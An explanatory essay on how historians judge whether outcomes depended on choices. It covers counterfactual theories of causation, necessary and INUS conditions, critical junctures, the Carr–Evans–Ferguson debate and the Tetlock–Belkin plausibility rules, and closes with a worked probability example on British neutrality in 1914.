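# Judging Whether a Historical Choice Was Contingent: Counterfactuals, Near Misses and Process Tracing

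## What does it mean for an outcome to depend on a choice?

Historical contingency is the degree to which events could have turned out otherwise. An outcome is contingent if it would probably have been different had a choice that was really open gone the other way. Nearly every claim about the causes of an event involves contingency. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, cites the familiar claims that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and that the United States would not have gone to war in Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had been president instead of George W. Bush. Each is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Its antecedent is the imagined change (the archduke lives) and its consequent is the supposed result (no world war).

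### Two assassins

Suppose an assassin waits for a dictator at a parade, fires once and kills him. Nobody else is plotting against him. His death counterfactually depends on her shot because both events happened and he would have lived through the day if she had not fired. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this relation in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his test. We imagine the possible world most like the actual one except that she holds her fire, and ask whether the dictator survives in it. The past normally stays as it was until just before the change. This rules out what Lewis called backtracking, such as arguing that she would have held her fire only if the police had found her first, and that they would then have cancelled the parade.

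In a variation of this case, a second assassin stands beside her. Both take aim, but he lowers his gun when he sees her pull the trigger. Although she still kills the dictator, the death no longer depends on her decision to shoot, because he would have killed the dictator if she had not fired. He is a backup cause, and philosophers call this arrangement pre-emption. If both assassins fire and two fatal bullets strike together, the death is overdetermined, meaning that it has separate causes and removing one of them would not have prevented it.

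"She caused it" and "it would not have happened without her" are therefore different claims, though people arguing about history often conflate them. *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* (2025) argues that historians gain most from spelling out the alternative in cases like these, where one event pre-empts another or several seem to play the same part.

A verdict about dependence holds only for a given date, because a backup is available only for a time. Just before the first assassin fired, the dictator would have died whatever she did, since the second assassin was ready to act. Once her bullet was in the air, the second assassin had stood down, and a gust of wind could have saved him. Lewis could therefore still explain causation in terms of dependence by dividing the story into steps. The death depended on the bullet in flight, and the bullet depended on her.

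Dependence also comes in degrees. If the second assassin is a poor shot who hits once in five attempts, the dictator might have survived without the first assassin. Lewis later allowed for this by saying that an outcome depends on a cause if the chance of the outcome would have been much lower without that cause. Most historical claims are of this weaker kind, so the definition of a contingent outcome includes the word "probably".

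### Was the choice open, and did the outcome depend on it?

Gore would have become president in 2001 if a few spoiled ballots in Florida had counted for him. Levy insists that whether he would then have kept the United States out of Iraq is a separate and harder question. The political scientist Frank Harvey studied that question at book length and concluded that a Gore administration would probably have gone to war as well. If Harvey is right, the war did not depend on the election, even though the election could easily have gone the other way.

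In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney similarly distinguish contingent (unexpected) events from causally important ones, and call an event "critical" only if it was both. A choice or other turning point can therefore be contingent, causally important, both or neither. The examples below include political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's view that the First World War would almost certainly not have occurred without the archduke's assassination.

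| | The outcome depended on it | The outcome did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **It could have gone otherwise** | The assassination at Sarajevo in 1914, if Lebow is right | The Florida vote of 2000, if Harvey is right about Iraq |
| **It could not realistically have gone otherwise** | The vote of the US Congress for war with Japan, the day after Pearl Harbor | The work of the clerk who called the roll for that vote |

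Congress had the legal power to refuse, and a refusal would have changed the war in the Pacific. But only one member voted no, and nobody could have expected a different result. Another clerk would have read out the same names. García-Montoya and Mahoney note that historians usually ignore events this trivial and expected. The one large exception they give is when many small, unremarkable causes all push the same way and add up to a surprising outcome that no single event explains.

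The Sarajevo case shows how an accidental cause can have an inevitable effect. The plot against the archduke came close to failing, and Levy judges that, beforehand, it was more likely to fail than to succeed. This makes the war equally improbable only if the histories in which the archduke survives lead away from war. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, pictures possible histories as lines on a page, which fan out when a small difference at the start becomes a large one at the end, and converge when many starting points lead to much the same place. If the rivalries of the great powers would have turned some later crisis into a war, the lines converge, and an unlikely murder set off a war that was coming anyway.

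The historian Paul Schroeder held roughly this view. Lebow starts from the accident and follows its consequences, whereas Schroeder asked what would have had to change for peace to last, and concluded that the changes were too many and too difficult. Levy accepts both as legitimate ways to use counterfactuals. The improbability of the trigger doesn't settle their dispute, which is about what would have happened without it.

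### Chance, unpredictability and free choice

Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, found that historians and social scientists use "contingency" in eight senses, some of them contradictory, and concluded that the word had too many meanings to be useful. It can still be useful if writers distinguish it from some related concepts.

An outcome can involve chance without being contingent. Suppose two assassins toss a coin to decide who shoots first, and the dictator dies either way. The toss is pure chance, but his death doesn't depend on it. Contingency doesn't require chance either. Even in a world where each state of affairs fixes the next, a slightly different beginning could have led to a different outcome. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, defines an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions.

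Some methodologists object that it makes no sense to assign odds to a single event that has already happened. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, quotes the political scientist James Mahoney as saying that, after the fact, the real probability of an outcome is either one or zero. Dunning replies that people routinely and sensibly reason otherwise. For example, commanders who review a successful mission want to know whether it had been likely to succeed or had merely been lucky. This is a good reply, because a claim of contingency depends on distinguishing outcomes that almost didn't happen from those that were likely all along, and nobody can do that if every past event has a probability of one.

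How unpredictable an event is depends on what an observer knows, and is separate from how much depends on the event. Ballinger discusses an example from the historian J. B. Bury, who imagined a meteorite killing Napoleon early in his career. Bury called this the purest of contingencies, because the meteorite's path had nothing to do with Napoleon's importance. Death at the hands of an assassin who hated his policies would have been less pure, because the killer's motive was connected to Napoleon's importance. But Europe would have lost its future emperor in both cases. The same caution applies to García-Montoya and Mahoney, who measure contingency against expectations, because an event that is surprising under one theory may be routine under another.

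Contingency does not require a free human act either. Levy reports the historian Geoffrey Parker's argument that, without unexpected shifts in the wind, the Spanish Armada could easily have won and Spain could have controlled England for a time. A free choice can also leave the outcome unchanged, as the first assassin's does. Historians can call a choice "open" without taking a side on free will, a question that Ben-Menahem's definition sets aside. Bouterse offers a usable minimum standard, under which an alternative is historically possible if nothing known about that time and place excludes it. This standard rules out Caesar wearing a watch, although no law of physics forbade it. Historians have stricter rules for choosing which alternatives deserve attention.

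### Coarse and fine outcomes

Whether an outcome depended on a choice also varies with how the outcome is described. When cars arrive on an island, drivers may start out on either side of the road, but once one side gets ahead everyone has a reason to join it. *The Study of Critical Junctures*, by Capoccia and Kelemen, takes this example from the economist Brian Arthur and compares it with the real history. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried the French standard to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and elsewhere. Everyone would probably have ended up keeping to the same side under any government, but the more specific outcome, that Belgians keep to the right, looks much more like the product of French decisions and victories.

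Dependence is easier to find when an outcome is described in more detail. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The February fire, with its exact date and course, depends on the rain, but few people would say that the rain caused the forest to burn. With enough detail, almost any outcome depends on almost everything that came before it, so a claim of dependence is no longer informative.

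The choice of period has a similar effect. Levy asks whether "no war" in the 1914 counterfactual means no local war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, and whether it covers that summer or the next several years. Suppose that, with the archduke alive, each year would have carried a 15 per cent chance of a general European war. The chance of war within ten years would then be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. On these invented figures, the assassination made a great difference to whether war came in 1914 but little difference to whether it came by 1924, so Lebow and Schroeder could each be right about one of these questions.

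Considering a longer period does not always strengthen the case for inevitability. Dunning recalls the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's argument about outcomes that need several steps in a row. If three independent steps each have a probability of 0.8, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.5, and if each has a probability of 0.7, it falls to about 0.3. Anyone who claims that one decision fixed a detailed result decades later has to show why the probability did not fall in this way.

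The antecedent needs the same care. The archduke might have survived because the gunman missed, because the gunman killed only the archduke's wife, or because nobody tried to kill him, and Austria-Hungary would have reacted differently to each. But every added detail makes the imagined world less probable, so Levy recommends moderate detail in both the antecedent and the consequent. Mahoney and Barrenechea (2019), in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, likewise find that choosing a level of generality requires a compromise between a counterfactual's importance and its plausibility.

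### Necessary, sufficient, INUS and SUIN conditions

Causal claims differ in what they imply would have happened without the cause. Mahoney, Kimball and Koivu (2009), in *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*, list five types of cause in historical explanations: necessary, sufficient, necessary and sufficient, and two compound types called INUS and SUIN. The example of the assassins can illustrate these types.

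A necessary condition is one without which the outcome does not occur. For example, a dictator must attend a parade to be shot there. A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome, though something else might also have caused it. A bullet through the heart is sufficient for death, and so is enough poison.

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie introduced the term INUS condition for an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, he proposed that causes are at least INUS conditions. If an assassin shoots a dictator, the loaded rifle is insufficient to kill the dictator by itself, but it is a necessary part of a sufficient combination that includes a steady aim and a clear view. That combination is unnecessary because poison could also have killed the dictator.

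A SUIN condition is a sufficient but unnecessary part of a condition that is insufficient but necessary for an outcome. Suppose that any killer needs a gap in the guard. The gap is necessary for the death but not sufficient. Bribing the captain is sufficient to open the gap but not necessary, because a sleeping sentry would also open it. The bribe is therefore a SUIN condition of the death.

Mahoney and Barrenechea conclude that counterfactuals about necessary and SUIN conditions are the most useful for testing claims about a single case. "Without X, no Y" describes the imagined world, so evidence about that world bears on it directly. "X is enough for Y" leaves open what happens when X is absent because, as Levy points out, some other sufficient cause may be present. An INUS claim leaves this open too. Removing the rifle closes one route to the death, but the claim doesn't specify the other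 routes. A SUIN claim does have a definite implication for the imagined world, because it concerns something the outcome requires. If there was no bribe, the sentry was awake, and no other gap existed, the dictator lives, and a historian can check whether the sentry was awake.

This is only a preference. Levy adds that removing a sufficient cause still removes one way the outcome could have happened, and so presumably makes it less likely. He also warns against treating a necessary cause as the most important one. A football team might have won if not for a dropped pass at the end of the game, but the same is true of countless earlier plays.

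The distinction also shows why García-Montoya and Mahoney overstate their case when they hold that an individually important cause of a contingent outcome must itself be contingent. This is true of a cause that comes close to guaranteeing its outcome, because if the cause was bound to happen, so was the result, but it isn't true of a cause that is necessary and far from sufficient. Even if the parade took place every year as expected, the killing could still surprise everyone.

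### Critical junctures

In the study of political institutions, Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than before or afterwards to affect the outcome in question. "Short" means short compared with what follows, so a decade may count if the outcome is a century away, but not if it is a year away. A juncture is also specific to an institution. A crisis that remakes a country's party system, for example, may leave its form of government untouched. A juncture does not have to produce change, because leaders may seriously consider a new course and then restore the old one.

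Capoccia and Kelemen treat contingency as central to the concept of a critical juncture. During a juncture, they argue, the usual economic, cultural and organisational limits on action loosen, so powerful people have more options and their decisions have larger effects. An earlier definition, by Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier, required only a period of significant change that takes different forms in different countries and is thought to leave different legacies. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons also leave contingency out of the definition, and stress earlier conditions that strongly shape what happens during the juncture. On their account, two countries may diverge at a juncture because they already differed when they reached it.

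Dunning prefers not to settle the matter in advance and asks for methods that can find either contingency or determinism. Anyone who calls a period a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense is already claiming that its choices were likely to matter, so the label cannot also serve as evidence that they did.

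## Should historians ask what might have happened?

Several eminent scholars have answered no. In a passage that Levy quotes, the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott wrote in 1933 that counterfactual history was "the complete rejection of history". E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, called it a parlour game, and the Marxist historian E. P. Thompson called it "unhistorical shit". Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, wrote a book against it, *Altered Pasts* (2013). Their reasons differ, so a reply to one objection may not answer the others.

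### Keeping to what happened

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, quotes Oakeshott's rule that the only question in history is what the evidence obliges us to conclude did take place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott*, he treated history as one of several distinct modes of thought and saw counterfactuals as an intrusion from another mode, science. He meant only to describe history "from the outside", as Reviews in History's *Experience and its Modes* points out, and was not telling historians how to work.

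The philosopher Daniel Nolan, in *The Possibilities of History*, replies that historians cannot find out what happened without weighing alternatives. Modern scholars have dated the prophet Zoroaster anywhere from the eighteenth century BC to the sixth, so most of them must be describing a past that didn't happen. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether historians should discuss alternatives when everybody already agrees about what happened, which is the disputed question.

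A better reply is that historians need counterfactuals to make causal claims. The sociologist Max Weber wrote in 1905 that "to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones". To know whether a battle mattered, historians have to consider how things would have gone without it or with another result. Nolan (2013), in *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals*, adds that even Oakeshott's question about what took place requires causal judgement, because a historian reading a chronicle has to decide whether it came from reliable witnesses or a hoaxer's imagination. Historians could keep Oakeshott's rule by giving up causes altogether, but then they could no longer write that one event shaped, produced or destroyed another.

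Thompson's remark is an insult without an argument, but its context suggests his reason for it. In *The Poverty of Theory*, Thompson (1978) was defending the study of history against the French philosopher Louis Althusser, some of whose followers had declared it worthless. Thompson wanted theories to be tested against evidence, and presumably thought that claims about invented events could not be. Evans later made this objection at greater length.

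### Carr's parlour game

In *What Is History?*, Carr argued that one could always play a parlour game with might-have-beens, but that they had nothing to do with history. He was answering critics who said he had written about the Russian Revolution as if it had been bound to happen. They wanted him to consider what would have followed if the tsar's minister Stolypin had finished his land reform, or if Kerensky's government had succeeded in 1917. Carr noticed that nobody asked whether the Wars of the Roses were inevitable. He thought people asked about the revolution because they had suffered from it or feared its consequences and wished it undone.

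In the same lecture, however, Carr granted that historians often assume people in the past had a choice, and discuss the courses available to them before explaining why they took one and not another. He thereby conceded much of what Niall Ferguson, the best-known defender of counterfactual history, asks for. In his introduction to *Virtual History* (1997), Ferguson argues that people in the past faced several possible futures without knowing which would come, and that nobody can understand their choices without recovering those futures.

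In Nolan's example from the early Cold War, American officials believed that Stalin would have kept his hold on northern Iran in 1946 if President Truman had not threatened him with force, and this belief encouraged them to stand up to Moscow in later confrontations. A historian of American policy has to take account of the belief whether or not it was true. Ferguson's argument is sound, but it shows only that people thought the future was open, and they may have been wrong.

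Carr also had a more serious argument, about accidents. In his example, Jones drives home drunk in a car with bad brakes and, at a blind corner, kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Carr accepted that Robinson would have lived if he had not smoked, but he dismissed the smoking as an explanation. His reason was that we can draw lessons from the drink, the brakes and the corner that apply to other accidents, whereas discouraging smoking would not make the roads safer.

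This argument about which counterfactuals deserve attention itself relies on counterfactuals. The brakes are relevant because sound brakes might have saved Robinson. The argument also assumes that the purpose of history is to find general lessons, but someone who wants to know how easily a particular outcome could have gone the other way has good reason to care about accidents. Carr saw no reason to believe that some other accident would have made up for Lenin's early death, which implies that Soviet history would have gone differently if Lenin had lived. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) finds another hidden counterfactual in Carr's view that Stalin hijacked the revolution, since it suggests that socialism would have developed differently without him.

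### Does every causal claim imply a counterfactual?

The usual defence of counterfactuals is that historians can't avoid them. Sunstein goes furthest, arguing that any claim of causation requires a statement that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. This is too strong, because a cause can produce an effect that would have happened anyway, as in the example of the two assassins. In Nolan's more everyday example, a clumsy guest breaks all the wine glasses in a house whose equally clumsy owner would have broken them by now. The guest's visit still explains why there are no glasses left.

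Claims about sufficient conditions are another exception, because they leave open what happens when the condition is absent. Levy points out that they do imply a different kind of counterfactual. If a dose of poison was enough to kill the dictator, he could have survived only if he had not taken it. But the reasoning here runs from a changed outcome back to the cause.

The defensible premise is therefore only that most causal claims in history imply some view of what would have happened otherwise, though not always that the outcome would have disappeared. This applies even to Evans's argument that historians prefer to pile up causes until an event is overdetermined, since that implies the event would still have happened without one of them. Evans also says that historians seldom call a cause necessary without adding "probably". Sunstein replies that Evans would hardly have withdrawn his objections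 if Ferguson had added the same word.

Evans also accepts that causal explanations imply counterfactuals, but he holds that these come "downstream", meaning that historians must first establish the cause from evidence before they can say what would have happened without it. The philosopher Martin Bunzl defends a place for counterfactuals but seems to agree about this order. Nolan reads him as saying that we use causal knowledge to work out counterfactuals, not the reverse. One of Bunzl's examples is a bridge that collapsed when it was first built. Engineers can explain the collapse by calculating the stress the wind put on the girders, without relying on a historian's sense of what might have been.

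Nolan answers that historians rarely have anything like an engineer's model. At the battle of Issus, the Persian king Darius fled while his army was still fighting Alexander the Great. A natural way to judge whether his flight helped cause the defeat is to ask what would have happened if he had stayed. If Alexander's men would soon have killed or captured him, his flight matters less. Nolan concedes that people can identify some causes without asking what would have happened otherwise. For example, anyone who feels a cold breeze beside an open window knows why the room is cold.

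The example of Issus is evidence against Evans's sequence, but it doesn't show that the order should be reversed, because nobody could say how long Darius would have held out without already knowing a good deal about what makes armies break. In practice, historians make judgements about causes and about what might have happened, and use each to correct the other.

When a causal claim does imply a counterfactual, the counterfactual usually covers only a short period. Saying that the archduke's murder caused the war in 1914 implies that war would probably not have come that summer without it, but implies nothing about whether Germany would have become a peaceful democracy by 1930. The argument from causation justifies asking what difference an event made, but gives little support to the long alternative histories that Evans chiefly attacks.

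### Arbitrary starts and untestable sequels

Levy separates three objections that critics often treat as one: that counterfactuals start at arbitrary points, that what follows is speculation, and that the results serve their authors' purposes.

Evans (2014) raises the complaint about starting points in a review of Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives! A World Without World War I*, objecting that Lebow derives many contradictory futures from the archduke's survival. But a starting point is not arbitrary just because several futures could follow from it. Nolan argues that there is no right answer to who would have been president in 1990 if Abraham Lincoln had survived the shooting in 1865, because many futures are equally good candidates. In all the reasonable ones, though, Lincoln would still have been president two months later. A historian can limit claims to what the reasonable futures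 have in common.

A historian's question often supplies the starting point for a counterfactual. To explain why a general war broke out in 1914 and not in 1911, when France and Germany quarrelled over Morocco, a historian has to consider how war might have come in 1911. Scholars have also proposed rules for choosing plausible changes, and the objection that counterfactuals are arbitrary applies most strongly to writers who ignore these rules.

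Claims about what would have happened next face a deeper difficulty. Historians judge one another by their use of sources, as Onion explains in *What If Historians Started Taking the What If Seriously*, and an imagined world leaves none. Lebow replies that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, because both depend on inference. He and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries for a book on Cold War crises and still found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's main decisions.

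Evidence can also count against a counterfactual. After the Cuban missile crisis, many American officials and scholars held that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been firmer in earlier confrontations. But Soviet evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested to Lebow that Khrushchev had instead overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared an imminent American invasion of Cuba. Some counterfactuals can be estimated numerically. The historian Jay Winter used prewar life insurance records to estimate what British death rates would have been in 1914–18 without the First World War, then compared them with the actual rates to find how the losses were spread across age groups.

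These examples show that evidence can bear on a counterfactual, but Lebow overstates when he calls the construction of factual history "entirely imaginary". Documents and photographs can establish that Soviet missiles reached Cuba, and documents can establish what Khrushchev feared and wanted, but they cannot establish what he would have done if Kennedy had acted differently. A counterfactual claim is only slightly less certain than a factual one when it concerns the next decision of a well-documented leader, but far less certain when it concerns the state of Europe fifty years later.

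Evans also argues that writers of counterfactual history are inconsistent. He says they invoke chance to save the archduke, then treat each later event as the inevitable result of the one before. This is a fair criticism of anyone who describes the later events with confidence, but not of a writer who gives each step a probability and stops when the result becomes too uncertain to be useful.

### Convenient conclusions

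Evans believes that most counterfactual history is wishful thinking, and the genre's past includes many examples. Sunstein describes two early ones from Evans's book. In 1836 a French admirer of Napoleon published a history in which the emperor conquers the world. In 1857 the philosopher Charles Renouvier, a critic of Catholicism, imagined a Europe that was free and peaceful because Catholicism had never gained much influence.

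Evans finds the same habit in recent professional work. John Charmley argued in 1993 that a compromise peace with Hitler would have saved the British Empire. Ferguson suggested that if Britain had stood aside in 1914, even for a few weeks, Europe might have become something like today's European Union, without the damage that two world wars did to British power overseas. Evans answers that there is no evidence Germany would have had more limited war aims if Britain had stayed neutral. Prospect's *Altered Pasts by Richard J Evans* describes his targets as predominantly right-wing. Rosenfeld (2014), in *Whither 'What If' History?*, sums up his critique as "plausibility, politicization, and popularity".

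A convenient conclusion may still be true. Carr warned that "to uncover the sources of a belief is not to dispose of it" when discussing why people in troubled times stress the role of chance. By the same reasoning, his suspicion of people who wished the Bolsheviks had lost doesn't show that their conclusions were wrong.

Writers can also make a cause look better without using counterfactuals. Carr tells how the secretary of Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister who died in 1929, published three thick volumes from his 300 boxes of papers. The documents were real, but the selection gave most space to Stresemann's successes in the West and too little to his less fruitful dealings with the Soviet Union. The British and American governments later photographed the papers, so scholars could compare the selection with the originals. An imagined past has no originals to check, which makes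 a biased counterfactual harder to test and to expose.

Stating the counterfactual openly is a partial remedy, since opponents can then attack each step, as Evans did with British neutrality. Nolan thinks that historians' disagreements about an imagined case also show what each had assumed about the real one. This is one of his eight reasons to take counterfactuals seriously. Four of them, including this one and the use of counterfactuals against hindsight bias, do not depend on knowing which counterfactuals are true.

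### Great men and large forces

According to Sunstein, Evans also accuses the genre of naively assuming that powerful individuals can override the forces of their time. One of his examples is a 1979 essay in which Benjamin Franklin calms the colonists' discontent and prevents the American Revolution. Ferguson invited the charge by presenting his collection as an antidote to determinism, and Levy thinks this association helps explain why Carr and others who stressed social forces were so hostile.

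But the method does not favour either side. Imagining a different leader can also show that the leader made little difference, as Harvey concluded about Bush and Iraq. Schroeder's case that war was coming in 1914 is just as counterfactual as Lebow's case that it wasn't. The economist Robert Fogel built a statistical model of the United States without railways and found only modest economic effects, which made a famous cause look less important. Evans respects this work but denies that it asks a "what if" question. He defines a counterfactual as a change that leads to a different outcome, and Levy objects that this definition assumes what the analysis is supposed to find out.

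Evans himself uses a counterfactual to support a structural explanation. In his review of Lebow, he reasonably argues that the conflict between Austria and Serbia would have continued, and quite possibly deepened, if the archduke had lived.

### What critics and defenders now accept

Moderates on each side disagree less than their language suggests. Evans allows counterfactuals for strictly limited purposes, and Nolan agrees with him that long, detailed alternative histories are marginal to good historical practice. Sunstein, who defends the genre, would also dismiss any counterfactual that gets the known history wrong, depends on an elaborate chain of events, or changes so much that nothing else can stay the same, such as giving mobile phones to Nazi Germany.

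Evans and Nolan still disagree about how openly historians should reason about alternatives. Evans approvingly quotes Weber as saying that judgements of possibility are, and must be, hidden in every line of a historical book. Nolan checked the essay Evans cites and found only a statement that every line must contain such judgements, with nothing about hiding them. He objects that hiding these judgements also hides the reasoning behind a history's causal claims.

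The more recent *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* argues that setting out an alternative in full is most useful in complicated cases such as pre-emption. This is compatible with Evans's view that simpler explanations can do without a counterfactual.

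## Which imagined alternatives are plausible enough to test a claim?

Fearon (1991) points out in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that when an experiment is impossible, researchers have only two ways to test whether one event caused another. They can find real cases that resemble the original but lack the supposed cause, or imagine the original case without it. Real cases may differ from the original in ways nobody has noticed. An imagined case avoids this problem if everything else in it stays the same, but nobody can observe how it ends, so its value depends on how carefully its author constructs it.

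The best-known rules for doing so are the six that Tetlock and Belkin (2020) proposed in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a collection first published in 1996. Levy later revised the list and added the last three tests below, which other scholars had helped to develop.

| Rule | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Clarity | What exactly changes, what follows, and by what steps? |
| Logical consistency (cotenability) | Can all the argument's assumptions be true together? |
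| Historical consistency (minimal rewrite) | How little of the known past has to change? |
| Fit with theory | What general knowledge supports each step? |
| Fit with statistical evidence | How often has this step followed in similar cases? |
| Projectability | Does the same reasoning correctly predict cases outside this one? |
| Limited time span | How many steps and years separate the change from the result? |
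| Redirecting counterfactuals | What might have brought history back to its actual course? |
| Comparison with rivals | Does the best opposing counterfactual do better on these tests? |

### Stating the change

A clear counterfactual needs a time limit. A historian writing for the American Historical Association (2015) recalls a professor who disdained the question of what would have happened if Gavrilo Princip had failed to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, saying the world war would have broken out sooner or later anyway. Because that claim sets no date, no number of peaceful years could count against it.

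The author also has to list whatever else the change requires. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Lebow objects that towns would have needed to know that human action could slow the disease and to have the power to restrict trade and travel over merchants' protests, neither of which was realistic. European authorities did not use large-scale quarantines against plague until the eighteenth century.

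### Keeping the assumptions consistent

A counterfactual's supporting assumptions must be compatible with its antecedent and with each other, a requirement the philosopher Nelson Goodman called "cotenability". The usual example of a failure is Robert Fogel's study of the American economy without railways, which assumed that other forms of transport would have filled the gap, including more canals and an earlier motor car. The social theorist Jon Elster replied that a society with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Levy suggests that Fogel might escape this objection if laws or political pressure had blocked only railways. But this is a different antecedent, and Fogel would then have had to ask what else such a government would have done.

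Contradictions are harder to spot when they involve a person's character. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election, which he narrowly lost, and had faced the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He was more hawkish than Kennedy, so he might well have bombed the missile sites instead of blockading the island. But Lebow points out that the same hawkishness would probably have led Nixon to send American forces to support the failing invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. If the invasion had then overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba for Khrushchev to send missiles to, and so no missile sites to bomb.

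### Changing as little as possible

The minimal-rewrite rule, which goes back to Max Weber, applies only to the antecedent, because the exercise is meant to discover how large the effect would be. Levy adds that the best antecedents were more likely beforehand than what actually happened. At Salamis in 480 BC, for example, a much larger Persian force lost to the Greeks, so a Persian victory is easy to imagine. Close elections and deaths in office are also useful, because they replace one leader while leaving the economy, the institutions and the balance of power much as they were.

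Historians cannot test whether democracy would have prevented the Cold War by imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed too much else. Even small changes have side effects. A different president, for example, would appoint different advisers and have a different relationship with Congress. Historians therefore cannot change exactly one thing. They can only list the most important side effects and ask whether they matter to the result.

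The plausibility of an imagined alternative depends on more than the number of changes it requires. Lebow would prefer several small, realistic alterations to a single unrealistic one. Pascal famously suggested that Roman history might have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been less attractive. Lebow accepts that this change is small but objects that nothing in the circumstances would have produced a different nose. By contrast, the bullet that hit Ronald Reagan in 1981 could easily have lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ.

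Counterfactuals that meet this standard describe "plausible worlds". Those that ignore it are "miracle" counterfactuals, which do not have to explain how the imagined world came about. In Tetlock and Belkin's example, NATO would not have allowed the slaughter of Bosnians if the Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins. The premise is impossible, but it raises the question of whether Western governments would have acted sooner for victims who aroused more sympathy. Miracle counterfactuals can expose a double standard or an unstated assumption in a theory, but they are poor evidence about what would have happened. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons, partly because they remembered the Second World War. His imagined world still included the Cuban missile crisis, but Lebow observes that Khrushchev would have had little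 reason to put conventional missiles in Cuba.

### Did anyone consider the alternative?

Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter rule, under which historians should count only alternatives that people at the time are recorded as having considered. This stops writers from crediting past leaders with ideas that became obvious only later. But it excludes accidents, illnesses, impulses and changes in the weather, since nobody deliberates about them. Lebow notes that it would rule out Hitler's death in the car crash that nearly killed him in 1930. The rule also favours governments whose members felt safe writing down their thoughts.

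Ferguson broke the rule himself in *The Pity of War*, where he argued that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War. His case relied on a 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to the German army. The chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and Ferguson called the extra spending politically impossible.

Paul Schroeder accepted that historians should study the options that contemporaries weighed, but he also wanted them to study those that contemporaries overlooked or failed to take seriously. Leaders can miss a workable policy, and the oversight may be what needs explaining. Levy turns this into a test by asking why leaders missed the option. If a message went astray in a system that normally worked, imagining its arrival is a minimal rewrite. If leaders ignored the option because they thought its disadvantages too great or feared a reaction at home, imagining that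 they chose it is not a minimal rewrite, because they would have had the same reasons in the imagined world. This test is a better guide than Ferguson's rule because it admits accidental oversights and excludes options that leaders discussed but were never likely to choose.

### How strict should the rules be?

An imagined world leaves no records, so historians have to support each step away from the antecedent with knowledge of how people and states behave elsewhere. Tetlock and Belkin therefore ask for consistency with established theories and statistical patterns. They also ask for projectability, which means that the principle behind a step must yield testable predictions about new cases. A principle invented to explain a single event would leave historians "marooned in hypothetical worlds of our own subjective making", as Tetlock and Belkin put it.

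Good evidence exists in American football, where analysts can estimate a team's chance of winning at any point in a game and so judge how much a dropped pass mattered. No comparable estimates exist for decisions to go to war. Levy therefore relaxes the statistical rule and requires consistency with the available evidence, including case studies and documents. He also allows different theories to support different steps, as long as the theories don't contradict one another.

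Lebow thinks this part of the list demands too much. He wrote in 2000 that after fifty years of research, political science had no established laws from which to derive a counterfactual. Most theories of international relations concern large structures, such as the distribution of power, that nobody can change without a miracle. The most believable antecedents are missed messages, illnesses and assassinations, which lie outside any theory of politics. He also rejects Fearon's later proposal to consider only causes very close in time and space to their effects. He agrees with the political scientist Steven Weber that this encourages scholars to vary only the factors they already think they understand.

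Lebow's eight criteria keep the demands for clarity, consistency and small changes, but require writers only to state the theories and assumptions they rely on. He concedes that his list can weed out bad counterfactuals but cannot validate good ones. A reply to Levy in *ISSF Forum 15* (H-Diplo/ISSF, 2017) argues that research communities follow different rules because they use counterfactuals for different purposes. Lebow mainly wants to open minds, and his looser standard suits that aim.

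Lebow is right that an antecedent doesn't have to come from a theory, since no theory explains why a driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo. But anyone testing a causal claim also has to say what the German government would have done next. That depends on how governments behave, so the answer needs support from other cases. Mitchell's *Case Studies, Counterfactuals, and Causal Explanations* shows what happens without such support. Mitchell applied a set of criteria to counterfactual explanations of the collapse of the energy company Enron, and found both the explanations and the policy advice based on them suspect.

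### Long chains and second chances

Ferguson suggests that British neutrality in 1914 could have led to something like today's European Union. Lebow lists the further events this would require. Germany would have to defeat France, then defeat Russia, and then organise the continent in a way that benefits other nations. Those nations would have to accept its dominance, and Germany would have to want no more wars or colonies. If each of these five steps has, generously, an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Germany would also have to become a liberal democracy, and adding this sixth step at the same odds lowers the chance to about 26 per cent.

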